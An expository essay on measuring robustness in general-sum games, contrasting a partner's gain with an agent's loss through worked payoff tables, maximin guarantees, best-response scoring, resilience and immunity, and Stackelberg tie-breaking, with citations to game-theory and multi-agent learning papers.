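# Exploitation and damage in general-sum games: when a partner's gain is not the agent's loss

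## How a partner's gain and an agent's loss come apart

Game theory is the study of games, which are situations where several players make decisions and the result for each depends on what the others do. A player's payoff is a number that records how good an outcome is for that player. Chess and two-player poker are zero-sum games, meaning that the two payoffs always add up to zero, so whatever one player wins the other loses. Most dealings between people, firms or computer programs are not zero-sum. A buyer and a seller can both profit from a sale, and both sides of a lawsuit can end up poorer. A general-sum game is one in which the players' payoffs need not add up to a constant.

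The difference between a partner's gain and an agent's loss matters for measuring robustness, which is how well a player holds up when another player adapts to it. The usual test fixes the strategy of one player, the agent, and lets the other search for the reply that earns it the most. The second player is called the partner, whatever its aims. In a zero-sum game, the tester can measure either the partner's gain or the agent's loss, because the two are equal. In a general-sum game, they can differ. The partner may gain without hurting the agent, or hurt both the agent and itself, and a strategy that scores well on one measure may score badly on the other.

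### Policies, best responses and security

A policy is a rule for play that covers every situation the player might face. In the simplest games, each player moves only once. St-Pierre, Hoock and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically Reinforcing a Game AI*, describe such a matrix game as a table in which one player privately picks a row, the other privately picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the rewards. A pure policy picks the same row every time, while a mixed policy picks among the rows with set probabilities. The payoff of a mixed policy is its expected payoff, which is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

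A best response is a policy that gives a player its highest payoff against a given policy of the other player. In the notation of *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023), player i's best-response payoff is the maximum of uᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) over all policies σ′ᵢ open to that player, with σ₋ᵢ, the policies of everyone else, held fixed. Fixing the other policies makes the search much easier. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which presents an agent called Solly for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, points out that the search then reduces to an ordinary single-player decision problem, which a fairly small neural network can learn. When every player's policy is a best response to the others', the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

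A player's security value is the highest expected payoff the player can guarantee whatever the other player does. Each of the player's policies, including mixed ones, has a lowest expected payoff that the other player could hold it to, and the security value is the highest of these.

An exploiter is a partner that plays a best response, which maximises its own payoff regardless of what the agent receives. A spiteful adversary is a partner that minimises the agent's payoff, even when this lowers its own.

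### Why one number is enough in a zero-sum game

Write u₁ for the agent's payoff and u₂ for the partner's, and suppose that u₂ = −u₁ in every outcome. Fix the agent's policy π and let σ range over the partner's policies. The partner's best-response payoff is

max u₂(π, σ) = max [−u₁(π, σ)] = −min u₁(π, σ),

where every maximum and minimum runs over σ. Whatever makes −u₁ as large as possible makes u₁ as small as possible, so the exploiter and the spiteful adversary choose the same replies.

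It remains to compare the sizes of gain and loss. Let v be the agent's security value. In a two-player zero-sum game the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, guarantees that the partner's security value is exactly −v, and v is the value of the game. Subtract −v from both ends of the line above:

max u₂(π, σ) − (−v) = v − min u₁(π, σ).

The partner's gain over what the game is worth to the partner, on the left side, equals the agent's shortfall from what the game is worth to the agent, on the right.

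In matching pennies, for example, each player shows a coin. The agent wins 1 from the partner if the coins match and loses 1 to the partner if they differ. The value of the game is 0. Suppose the agent shows heads 70 percent of the time. A partner that always shows tails wins 1 in 70 percent of rounds and loses 1 in the rest, so it gains an average of 0.4 a round and the agent loses the same amount.

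The equation also holds when the payoffs add up to some other constant. St-Pierre and colleagues, whose rewards always sum to 1, use both sides of it. For a program in the first seat, they measure its own shortfall, which is v minus the least it can get. For a program in the second seat, they measure how much the first player can win above v. They average the two figures for a program that can play both seats.

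*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) bases a safety guarantee on the same identity. Its poker program departs from equilibrium play to profit from weak opponents, which opens it to counter-attack. Before the program adopts a new policy, it computes how much a best-responding opponent could win from that policy beyond the value of the game, and it rejects the policy if the figure exceeds a budget. One line of the proof turns this limit on the opponent's winnings into a guarantee about the program's expected losses, by setting the program's payoff equal to minus the opponent's. The guarantee held in a stress test in Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game. Against an opponent that recomputed its best response whenever the program changed policy, the program's worst expected result was a loss of 0.0633 chips, on a hand for which it had computed the same figure.

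### Where the proof fails

Without the assumption that u₂ = −u₁, the first line of the proof no longer holds. The partner's best response still maximises u₂, but it need not minimise u₁. The agent gets at least as much against an exploiter as against a spiteful adversary, because the spiteful adversary minimises u₁. A test against exploiters can therefore overstate the agent's worst-case payoff but never understate it.

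The second step also fails in a general-sum game, because the partner's security value no longer follows from the agent's, and there may be several equilibria that give the same player different payoffs. The game therefore has no single value against which to measure both the partner's gain and the agent's loss.

The proof also works for payoffs that do not sum to zero, if the players' preferences are sufficiently opposed. In *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024) define a game as adversarial if the players rank all outcomes in opposite orders. They prove that, when players may randomise and also rank the randomised outcomes in opposite orders, this is equivalent to u₂ = −αu₁ + β for some positive α. Luce and Raiffa relied on this claim in 1957 and Aumann stated it in a 1987 survey, but Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou complained in 2009 that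 nobody had published a proof, and supplied one for games with finitely many actions. When this equation holds, the partner's gain is always α times the agent's loss, so the exploiter and the spiteful adversary still prefer the same actions.

The clause about randomised outcomes matters because two players can rank the plain outcomes in opposite orders and still have a common interest. Suppose a game has three outcomes, worth (10, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 10) to its two players. Their rankings of the three are opposed, but a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) is worth 5 to each of them, so both prefer it to (1, 1).

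### A game with three replies

A small game shows how a partner's gain can differ from the agent's loss. The agent chooses between the policies Open and Guarded, and the partner chooses among Share, Take and Wreck. Each cell gives the agent's payoff first.

| Agent's policy | Partner plays Share | Partner plays Take | Partner plays Wreck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | 1, 0 |
| Guarded | 3, 3 | 3, 2 | 0, 1 |

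The agent is like the owner of a store that the partner also uses. Posting a guard costs the owner 1. The guard stops the partner from taking things but not from burning the store down.

The baseline outcome is the pair of payoffs that results when the partner plays Share. The partner gain is the partner's actual payoff minus its baseline payoff, and the own loss is the agent's baseline payoff minus its actual payoff. Against Open, Take brings a partner gain of 1 and an own loss of 2, while Wreck brings a partner gain of −4 and an own loss of 3. Wreck harms the agent more than Take does, but it also harms the partner. Wreck is never in the partner's interest, because both other replies give the partner a higher payoff whichever policy the agent has chosen.

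Against Open, an exploiter plays Take, which gives it 5 and the agent 2. Against Guarded, it does best with Share, which gives each of them 3. Guarded is therefore the more robust policy on this test, because the agent gets 3 rather than 2.

A spiteful adversary plays Wreck against both policies. The agent then gets 1 with Open and 0 with Guarded, so Open is the more robust policy on this test. Open also guarantees the agent its security value, which is 1. Against Wreck, the agent's expected payoff equals the probability that it plays Open, so no mixture of the two policies can guarantee more.

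Both tests are correct. The guard gains the agent more than it gives up when the partner wants the goods, but it gains nothing when the partner wants the damage. A designer choosing between Open and Guarded therefore has to judge which partner to expect, and refining the payoffs further won't settle that.

### Every combination of signs

In a zero-sum game, if a change in the partner's play affects the payoffs, either the partner gains and the agent loses, or the reverse. The running example also contains every other combination. In each row of the table below, gains and losses are measured from the partner's old reply, which is the baseline, to its new one.

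| Partner's payoff | Agent's payoff | Change of reply | Agent's policy | Partner gain | Own loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rises | falls | Share to Take | Open | 1 | 2 |
| rises | stays level | Take to Share | Guarded | 1 | 0 |
| rises | rises | Wreck to Share | Open | 4 | −3 |
| falls | falls | Share to Wreck | Open | −4 | 3 |
| falls | stays level | Share to Take | Guarded | −1 | 0 |
| falls | rises | Take to Share | Open | −1 | −2 |
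| stays level | falls | Share to Take | even mix of Open and Guarded | 0 | 1 |
| stays level | rises | Take to Share | even mix of Open and Guarded | 0 | −1 |

A tester is most likely to be misled when the partner gains and the agent loses nothing. For example, a learning partner facing Guarded might start with Take and then learn to play Share, which raises its own payoff from 2 to 3 and leaves the agent's at 3. A tester who watched only the partner's score, as one safely could in poker, would wrongly report that the partner had found a weakness.

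The two bottom rows need a mixed policy. If the agent plays Open and Guarded with equal probability, the partner expects 3.5 from either Share or Take, but the agent expects 3.5 if the partner shares and only 2.5 if it takes. The partner can therefore harm the agent without lowering its own payoff, and "the agent's payoff against an exploiter" is undefined until we specify how the exploiter breaks ties. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) reports exploitability for zero-sum games, but for general-sum games it reports the agent's expected payoff against a best response that breaks ties in the agent's favour, which would be 3.5 in this example. It describes both figures as measuring play against a "perfectly rational selfish opponent". A more cautious tester could break ties against the agent instead.

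The word "defection" covers only part of this table. Under one formal definition, a player defects by changing its action in a way that raises its own payoff but lowers the weighted sum of everyone's payoffs. With equal weights, moving from Share to Take against Open is a defection because the partner's payoff rises from 4 to 5 while the total falls from 8 to 7. Moving from Share to Wreck hurts the agent more and lowers the total far more, but it is not a defection because the partner does not gain. Harming another player at one's own expense is usually called spite. With equal weights, no one can defect in a constant-sum game, because the total never changes.

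### Baselines and units

The size of a gain or loss, and even its sign, depends on the baseline. When the agent plays Open, Wreck lowers the agent's payoff by 3 relative to Share but by only 1 relative to Take. Relative to the agent's security value of 1, the payoff it can guarantee itself, Take does no harm, because it leaves the agent with 2. A reader's comment under *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer*, an online essay on game-theoretic vocabulary, gives the example of two people who arm-wrestle for a candy bar. Their contest is zero-sum if they would otherwise have split the bar, positive-sum if neither would have had one, and negative-sum if each would have had a whole bar.

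Measuring losses from a different baseline for each policy can also hide a difference between policies. Compared with Share, Wreck lowers the agent's payoff by 3 under both Open (from 4 to 1) and Guarded (from 3 to 0). The losses are equal, but the agent's payoff is still higher under Open because it started higher. A ranking of policies should therefore compare payoffs directly or measure every loss from the same baseline.

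Whether payoffs sum to a constant also depends on the units used for each player. Payoffs in game theory represent preferences, so multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive number doesn't change that player's preferences or choices. In the essay's example, matching pennies, each player gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so the payoffs always sum to 1. Multiplying one player's payoffs by 100 leaves the game strategically the same, but the payoffs no longer sum to a constant. The essay concludes that "zero-sum" should refer to games whose outcomes all lie on a line of negative slope, which agrees with the theorem of Khan and colleagues.

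The claim that the agent loses twice what the partner gains from Take assumes a common scale, such as money that matters equally to both. Multiplying the partner's payoffs by 10 would raise the partner's gain to 10 while the agent's loss stayed at 2. Whether Take against Open is a defection also depends on the scale, because defection is defined using weights on the two players' payoffs. If one unit of the partner's payoff counts for more than two of the agent's, Take against Open is no longer a defection.

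This objection does not affect the sign table, because rescaling a player's payoffs cannot turn a gain into a loss. It also does not affect the two opposite rankings of Open and Guarded. Each ranking compares the agent's payoffs only with one another, and the partner's best responses do not depend on the units of its payoffs. The players' payoffs need a common scale only when a measure weighs one player's payoff against the other's.

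### Words and formulas in published definitions

Most published measures of this kind are called exploitability, and many of them switch between the partner's gain and the agent's loss without saying so. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) describes exploitability as the "expected payoff deficit" of a policy against an optimal adversary, which sounds like the agent's loss, but its formula averages how much each player could gain by switching to a best response. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) does the reverse. It describes what players can gain by deviating, but one of the two terms in its formula is the lowest payoff to which the second player can hold the first. In *Approximate exploitability* (2020), the measure is a guarantee about worst-case performance and is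 based on a best response. In *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024), the attacker's stated goal is to reduce the victim's performance, but its formal objective is to maximise its own reward.

None of this causes problems in these papers, because they apply the definitions only to zero-sum games. Li, Schultz and colleagues compute exploitability only for Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, and rank their programs in general-sum games by tournament methods instead. *DiffFP* (2025), on training agents for competitive play, states explicitly that the agents' rewards are negatives of each other, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) keeps to two-player zero-sum games because the adversary's goals are obvious there. It adds that agents from positive-sum settings may be easier to exploit, since they may have learned to cooperate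 in ways that others can abuse.

Whether a partner's gain is the agent's loss depends on the number of players as well as the sum of the payoffs. Any two-player game becomes zero-sum if one adds a third player who receives minus the total of the other two, but the original pair can still help or hurt each other as before. *Beyond Reasoning* reports a three-player test in which one best-responding agent faced two copies of Solly and won about 0.25 units a round against the later versions. Even if the three payoffs sum to zero, that figure gives only the two copies' combined loss, not how it was divided between them.

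In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six language models play a lopsided, non-zero-sum version of matching pennies. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. The cells below show Row's prize first, then Column's, in multiples of a base amount u.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

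Foster varied the multiplier k over 2, 4 and 8. In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time at every k, and Column plays Left with probability 1/k. But at k = 8, when the models reasoned before answering and had no random-number tool, they chose Top as Row in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies. For models with access to such a tool, Foster then measured exploitability, the amount by which an informed opponent could beat its own equilibrium payoff. For four of the six models, the opponent's estimated gain was about 4 to 14 percent, averaged over both roles and all values of k.

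That average combines one constant-sum game with two that are not. At k = 2, the payoffs in every cell add up to 3u. If a model playing Row always chooses Top, Column answers with Right and gets 2u instead of its equilibrium 1.5u, a gain of 0.5u, while Row drops from 1.5u to u, a loss of 0.5u. At k = 8, Column's reply and gain are the same, but Row's equilibrium payoff is 1.875u, so Row loses 0.875u. The measure is the right one for Foster's question, which was whether an opponent could profit, but it does not reflect the model's much larger loss at k = 8.

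The payoff table for k = 8 also contains the two extreme cases. If Row plays its equilibrium policy, Top half the time, Column cannot gain anything, and the policy's exploitability is zero. But Column earns 1.5u from either reply, so it can lower Row's payoff from 1.875u to 1.5u by always playing Right, without reducing its own. Row can prevent this by playing Top only one time in eight, which guarantees it 1.875u whatever Column does. Column's best response is then Left, which earns Column 1.875u, 0.375u more than at equilibrium, without reducing Row's payoff.

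## Assuming a partner that minimises the agent's payoff

The most cautious measure of robustness scores a policy π by the agent's lowest expected payoff, min u₁(π, σ), where σ ranges over everything the partner can do. A policy with the highest possible score is a maximin policy, and its score is the agent's security value. In the running example, Open scores 1 and Guarded scores 0.

In their 1944 book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern extended this standard from zero-sum games to other games. They wrote that what a player can get for itself is what it can get even if the opponent is "guided by the desire to inflict a loss" (quoted in Ismail, *Maximin equilibrium*, 2014).

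### What the guarantee covers

The score is a lower limit on the agent's expected payoff against any partner, as long as the payoff table includes everything the partner can do. A designer who relies on it does not need to know what the partner wants, or whether the partner is malicious, faulty or mistaken about the game. The limit holds even if the partner has read the agent's program.

*Competitive Safety Analysis* (Tennenholtz, 2011; first presented in 2002) makes this case for software agents. Its example is an agent that routes a user's messages through a network shared with other people's agents. A Nash equilibrium policy is a best response only if the other agents play their parts, and they may not, because machines fail and participants are not always rational. A policy that guarantees close to the equilibrium payoff would serve the user better.

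Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, point out some practical advantages. A player can work out its maximin policy from its own payoffs alone, but it needs the other player's payoffs as well to find an equilibrium. If a game has several equilibria and the players aim at different ones, both can end up below their security values, which cannot happen to players who use maximin policies. Maximin policies are also easy to compute. If the agent plays action i with probability pᵢ, it has to choose the probabilities and a number v so that

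v is as large as possible, subject to Σᵢ pᵢ u₁(i, j) ≥ v for every partner action j.

This is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Nobody knows a comparably fast method for finding mixed equilibria, even with two players.

### A guarantee that costs nothing

One might expect the agent to pay for its guarantee by earning less when the partner turns out to be harmless. Aumann and Maschler (1972), in *Some thoughts on the minimax principle*, discussed a game that is not zero-sum and in which the guarantee equals the equilibrium payoff. Ismail gives a strategically equivalent version, with the agent's payoff first in each cell:

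| | Partner plays a | Partner plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays a | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| Agent plays b | 1, 13 | 5, 1 |

In the only equilibrium, the agent plays action a with probability ¾ and the partner plays action a with probability ½. The agent's expected payoff is 3 and the partner's is 4. The agent can also guarantee itself an expected payoff of 3, whatever the partner does, by playing a with probability ½. Its equilibrium policy doesn't guarantee this. If the partner always plays b, the agent's expected payoff falls to ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 5 = 2, while the partner still expects 4 and so loses nothing by harming the agent.

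The maximin policy looks much worse when measured by the partner's gain. Against an agent that plays *a* half the time, the partner can expect 7 by always playing *a*. That is 3 more than the partner expects at equilibrium, although the agent has lost nothing.

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1966 that players should use their maximin policies in such games. According to Ismail, Aumann and Maschler did not know what to recommend but were inclined to agree. Aumann was firmer by 1985, when he wrote, in a passage that Hargreaves Heap and Seven quote, that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". But a pair of maximin policies is not stable. The partner's maximin policy is to play action a with probability 1/4, and an agent that expected this would do better by always playing action b, which earns 4.

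Game theorists call such games unprofitable, because equilibrium play earns no more than the guarantee. Morgan and Sefton (2002), in *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, had people play two of them, and neither the equilibrium nor the maximin policy accounted for more than 53 percent of choices in either game. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (2025), in *Learning in unprofitable games*, analysed a class of such games with three actions per player and found that neither the pure equilibrium nor the pure maximin policy is stable under the learning processes they studied. These results are evidence against maximin as a prediction of how others will behave, but the guarantee holds however they behave.

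Aumann and Maschler's main example, which is a zero-sum game, does limit the guarantee. *Behavioral Strategies in Zero Sum Games in Extensive Form* (Ponssard, 1974) restates their point with a simplified poker hand. The first player receives a high or a low card with equal probability and may raise. The second player can then drop out and lose 1, or call, which loses 3 against a high card and wins 2 against a low one. The second player's maximin policy is to drop out two times in three, and no other policy gives a better guarantee before the deal. But if the first player raises only on high cards, then after a raise the maximin policy loses an average of ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 3 = 5/3, while dropping out would lose only 1. The guarantee is an average over the whole game, so it may not hold from a point partway through.

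### How near the guarantee comes to equilibrium

In most games, the payoff an agent can guarantee is lower than its equilibrium payoff, and Tennenholtz compares the two as a ratio. Roughly, a policy is C-competitive if it guarantees the agent at least 1/C of its payoff in the equilibrium that is worst for it.

In his simplest example, two senders each choose between two lines. Say the fast line is worth 1 to a sender using it alone, the slow line is worth 0.8, and sharing a line halves its value to each. In the mixed equilibrium, each sender uses the fast line two-thirds of the time and has an expected payoff of 2/3. A sender that uses it only four-ninths of the time still averages 2/3 whatever the other does, so C is 1. The equilibrium policy would average only 0.6 if the other sender always took the fast line. The game also has two equilibria in which the senders take different lines and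 get 1 and 0.8, both well above the guaranteed 2/3.

Tennenholtz proves that the match with the mixed equilibrium holds for a whole class of games with two actions each. The conditions are that no action dominates another, that a player's two actions never tie against the same reply, and that the maximin policy is mixed. Write the agent's payoffs as a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. The maximin policy makes the agent's payoff equal against both of the partner's actions, while in equilibrium the partner's mixture makes it equal for both of the agent's. Each calculation gives

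(ad − bc) / (a − b − c + d).

The result can fail if the maximin policy is pure. Tennenholtz gives a game in which the agent can guarantee 50 but gets 52 in the only equilibrium.

With many senders and two lines, the slower at least half as fast as the other, an agent can guarantee about eight ninths of its equilibrium payoff. For two lines of any speeds, it can guarantee three quarters. These guarantees are high because the other senders cannot crowd both lines at once. If the agent randomises suitably between the lines, the worst the others can do is split evenly across the two.

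Tennenholtz also shows that in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, a bidder can guarantee at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, of its equilibrium payoff. This guarantee depends on his assumption that nobody bids more than the item is worth to them. He makes this assumption because such bids are unwise and do not affect the equilibrium, but a rival prepared to overpay could outbid the agent every time and leave it with nothing. The result therefore excludes the most spiteful partners.

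In the running example, the agent's guaranteed payoff is far below its equilibrium payoff. In equilibrium, the agent mixes Open and Guarded evenly, and the partner mixes Share and Take evenly and never plays Wreck. The agent's expected payoff is 3 and the partner's is 3.5. Since the agent can guarantee only 1, C is 3.

A maximin policy with a low guarantee can still earn a lot in practice. Hargreaves Heap and Seven distinguish between what a maximin player is guaranteed and what it gets, which depends on the other player. They prove that two maximin players can both do better than in every Nash equilibrium, and that when one player has two actions and the other has three, this is not limited to a few exceptional cases. The running example is a game of this size. The agent's maximin policy is Open and the partner's is Share, which together give each player 4, more than either gets in equilibrium.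 But the agent's policy does not guarantee it 4, since a partner that played Take would leave it with 2.

### Deciding in advance who is a friend

Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, proposed a learning algorithm that makes the worst-case assumption about some partners but not others. The agent's designer must label each partner a friend or a foe before learning begins. The agent then learns from experience what each combination of actions is worth to it. If the partner is labelled a foe, the agent plays the maximin policy for those values. If the partner is labelled a friend, the agent assumes that the partner will help it reach the combination with the highest value.

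Neither "friend" nor "foe" fits a partner that simply pursues its own gain. In the running example, an agent told that its partner is a friend plays Open in the hope of getting 4, and one told that its partner is a foe also plays Open, because that guarantees 1. But Guarded is the better choice against an exploiter.

Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, replace the two labels, friend and foe, with a continuous scale. They observe that the meaning of "adversarial" is far from obvious when the players' payoffs are not tied together. In their model, the environment starts from a baseline policy and shifts it in response to the agent's policy. It chooses each action with probability proportional to the action's baseline probability multiplied by exp(βU), where U is the agent's expected payoff when the environment takes that action. β is positive for a friend, negative for a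 foe, and zero for an environment that does not react to the agent.

Ortega and Legg illustrate the scale with a machine that hides a reward behind one of two arms, choosing the first arm 40 percent of the time by default. An agent that always pulls the first arm wins 40 percent of the time at β = 0. Their formula gives about 64 percent at β = 1, 20 percent at β = −1 and 8 percent at β = −2. They conclude that an agent that cannot tell such environments apart will play worse than it could, even when the environment is friendly.

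The scale still cannot represent an exploiter, because it ignores the partner's own payoff. If the agent plays Open and the partner's baseline gives its three replies equal probability, the most likely reply is Share for every positive β and Wreck for every negative β. An exploiter would choose Take, which is never the most likely reply.

### Resilience and immunity

Littman's foe algorithm finds equilibrium payoffs when the game has what he calls an adversarial equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which no player is hurt if the others change their policies. In *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Rica Gonen and Joseph Halpern (2006) treat the Nash requirement and the no-harm requirement separately and extend both to groups.

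Let σ be a list of policies, one for each player. It is k-resilient if no member of any coalition of up to k players can gain when the coalition deviates together. In symbols, for every such coalition C, every joint policy τ that C could adopt and every player i in C,

uᵢ(τ, σ₋C) ≤ uᵢ(σ),

where σ₋C stands for the policies of everyone outside C. A Nash equilibrium is a 1-resilient list of policies.

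The list is t-immune if no group of up to t players can hurt anyone outside it. For every such group T, every joint policy τ that T could adopt and every player i outside T,

uᵢ(τ, σ₋T) ≥ uᵢ(σ).

Resilience therefore limits the deviators' gain, while immunity limits the loss to everyone else. Abraham and colleagues call a list of strategies (k, t)-robust if it is t-immune and no coalition of up to k players has a reason to deviate, even while up to t others do whatever they like. They wanted protocols for tasks such as secret sharing, in which several people each hold a piece of a secret and must pool their pieces to recover it. Most participants may be self-interested, but a few may have faulty machines or unexpected aims.

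Halpern illustrates resilience without immunity using a group of people at a bargaining table. If everyone stays, each gets a payoff of 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Everyone staying is k-resilient for every k, because nobody can get more than 2. It is not even 1-immune, because a single person who leaves lowers their own payoff by 1 and everyone else's by 2.

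The running example without Wreck contains the opposite case. When the agent plays Guarded and the partner plays Take, their payoffs are 3 and 2. If the partner switches to Share, the agent still gets 3, and if the agent switches to Open, the partner's payoff rises to 5. Neither can lower the other's payoff by switching, so the pair of policies is 1-immune. It is not 1-resilient, because the partner gains 1 by switching to Share. With Wreck available again, the pair is no longer 1-immune either, because the partner can reduce the agent's payoff to 0.

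In a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy profile σ is 1-immune exactly when it is an equilibrium, because one player can gain only what the other loses. In other two-player games, requiring both properties is restrictive because it fixes each player's payoff at its security value. If σ is 1-immune, the agent's policy guarantees it uᵢ(σ), so its security value is at least that high. If σ is also an equilibrium, the agent must get at least its security value, or it would switch to its maximin policy. The same argument applies to the partner. So if an equilibrium gives either player more than that player could guarantee, as the one in the running example does, the other player can harm that player by deviating.

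### Adversarial policies

In large games nobody can compute the worst partner exactly, so testers train one. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* recounts how Gleave and colleagues introduced this method in 2020. They fixed a victim's policy and trained an adversary against it using reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and reward. The games were zero-sum contests between simulated robots. After 3 percent as much training as the victim had received, an adversary could win by falling over and curling into a ball, a tactic that would be weak against most players but destabilised this victim. Further training made the victim robust to that adversary, but repeating the attack produced another that beat it.

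Since the adversary's reward was the negative of the victim's, it made no difference whether the adversary sought its own gain or the victim's loss. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave adjusted their games to keep the rewards opposed in this way. In Laser Tag, they took a point from any player that was hit. In Simple Push, which originally rewarded the defender only for its own distance from a target, they made the defender's reward the negative of the attacker's. These experiments show that strong policies can have severe weaknesses, but they cannot show which kind of partner to train in a general-sum game, where the two goals can differ.

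The victim's payoff against a trained adversary is only an upper bound on its worst-case payoff, because a better adversary might push the payoff lower.

### When every policy gets the same score

The main objection to the worst-case assumption is that it can make every policy look the same. Consider a game in which two players do well if they choose the same side, and give the partner one extra action that ruins the outcome for both:

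| Agent's policy | Partner plays Left | Partner plays Right | Partner plays Ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

Without Ruin, the worst-case score distinguishes between policies. Always playing Left or always playing Right scores 0, while playing Left one time in three guarantees 2/3. With Ruin, every policy scores −1. A carefully trained agent gets the same score as one that picks its actions at random, so a designer learns nothing by comparing them. An exploiter would match the agent's choice, which gives the agent 2 for Left and 1 for Right, and would never choose Ruin.

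The same happens in any game where the partner has an action that gives the agent its lowest possible payoff whatever the agent does. Many real situations come close to this, because wrecking a joint project is often easier than making it succeed. Researchers have also found identical scores in experiments, and some measure regret instead, which is the best payoff the agent could have had against a given partner minus the payoff it got.

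If the ruined outcomes differ slightly, the score does distinguish between policies, but a small difference can outweigh a much larger expected payoff. Ismail adds a third action, called trick, to both sides of the game based on Aumann and Maschler's. A player that plays trick always gets 0, and the other player loses a tiny amount ε if it plays a or b. The agent can then no longer guarantee itself 3, and its maximin policy is to play trick, which gives up an expected payoff of 3 to avoid any risk of losing ε. The old equilibrium remains, because a partner that switched to trick would get 0 instead of 4. Ismail proposes protecting the agent only against deviations that would benefit the partner.

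Wreck has a similar effect in the running example. Without it, Guarded guarantees the agent 3, which equals its expected payoff in equilibrium. Adding Wreck lowers the security value to 1 and changes the maximin policy from Guarded to Open, even though the partner always has a better reply than Wreck.

### When the agent can limit the harm

The objection applies only where the agent's policy does not affect the harm, and often it does. In Ortega and Legg's two-armed game, a foe that can hide the reward anywhere can always keep it from an agent that pulls the same arm every time, but an agent that picks an arm at random still wins half the time. Tennenholtz's message senders can also protect themselves by randomising. In both games, the worst-case score reflects a real difference in quality between policies.

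A tester can also restrict the adversary to harm that the agent could have avoided. Czempin and Gleave describe work from 2021 by Kuutti and colleagues, who trained simulated cars to cause collisions with a self-driving car. The driving policies were vulnerable even when the adversary could cause only preventable collisions. The researchers then trained the policies against a group of such adversaries, but kept the policies' behaviour close to the original because a policy built for hostile traffic might drive badly among ordinary cars.

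Although the partner can always play Wreck in the running example, the score rises with the probability that the agent plays Open, so no two policies tie. But if the partner is more likely to steal than to burn the store down, an agent that picks the highest-scoring policy gets 2 when it could have had 3. The usefulness of the worst-case ranking therefore depends on how often partners do harm that also hurts themselves.

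## Assuming a partner that pursues its own gain

Many of the programs an agent deals with exist to earn money for someone. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) gives as examples algorithms that bid in advertising auctions, set prices and allocate computing resources. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) describe an online marketplace whose owner studies the sellers' pricing algorithms and writes rules that capture as much of their profit as possible. The owner gains nothing from merely harming the sellers. Competition also favors programs that earn well, because people copy them and abandon the rest. If partners are built or selected to earn, a weakness in the agent matters when someone can profit from using it.

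### Scoring a policy against a best response

Under this assumption, a policy is scored by the agent's payoff when the partner plays a best response. The score of a policy π is u₁(π, σ*), where σ* is the partner's policy that maximises u₂(π, σ). Alongside the score, the tester should report the partner gain, which is u₂(π, σ*) minus the partner's baseline payoff. Open scores 2 with a partner gain of 1, and Guarded scores 3 with a partner gain of 0.

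A designer needs to know both the agent's payoff, which the designer wants to protect, and the partner gain, which indicates how hard a partner would work to find the weakness.

In the running example, the agent gets its best score from a mixed policy. Suppose the agent plays Open with probability p. The partner expects 3 + p from Share and 2 + 3p from Take, so it shares if p is below ½ and takes if p is above ½. The agent expects 3 + p when the partner shares and 3 − p when it takes. The agent's score therefore rises from 3 towards 3.5 as p increases from 0 towards ½, then drops to just under 2.5 once p passes ½. Similarly, a store owner who posts a guard slightly more than half the time removes the reason to steal and saves almost half the cost of a permanent guard.

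### When the partner is indifferent

At p = ½, the partner is indifferent between Share and Take, so the agent's score is 3.5 or 2.5 depending on which one the partner chooses.

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a policy and the other best responds. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) distinguishes an optimistic convention, in which the other player breaks ties in the leader's favour, from a pessimistic one, in which it breaks them against the leader. Under the optimistic convention, the agent's best policy is p = ½, which scores 3.5. Under the pessimistic convention, the agent has no best policy, because its score rises as p approaches ½ from below but drops to 2.5 at p = ½.

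Most of the literature uses the optimistic convention. The usual defence is a theorem of von Stengel and Zamir, which *Pure or Unstable* (2026) restates. For most choices of payoffs, a leader can get as close as it likes to the optimistic value without relying on goodwill. It does this by changing its policy slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly better for the other player. In the running example, the agent could play Open 45 percent of the time. The partner would lose 0.1 by taking, and the agent would get 3.45, only 0.05 less than the optimistic value.

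Tests in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) suggest that requiring a small margin of this kind usually lowers the leader's payoff only slightly. With follower payoffs ranging from −1 to 1, a margin of 0.001 caused no measurable loss. A margin of 0.01 lowered the leader's payoff by 2 or 3 percent of the optimistic payoff, and a margin of 0.1 lowered it by 21 to 39 percent.

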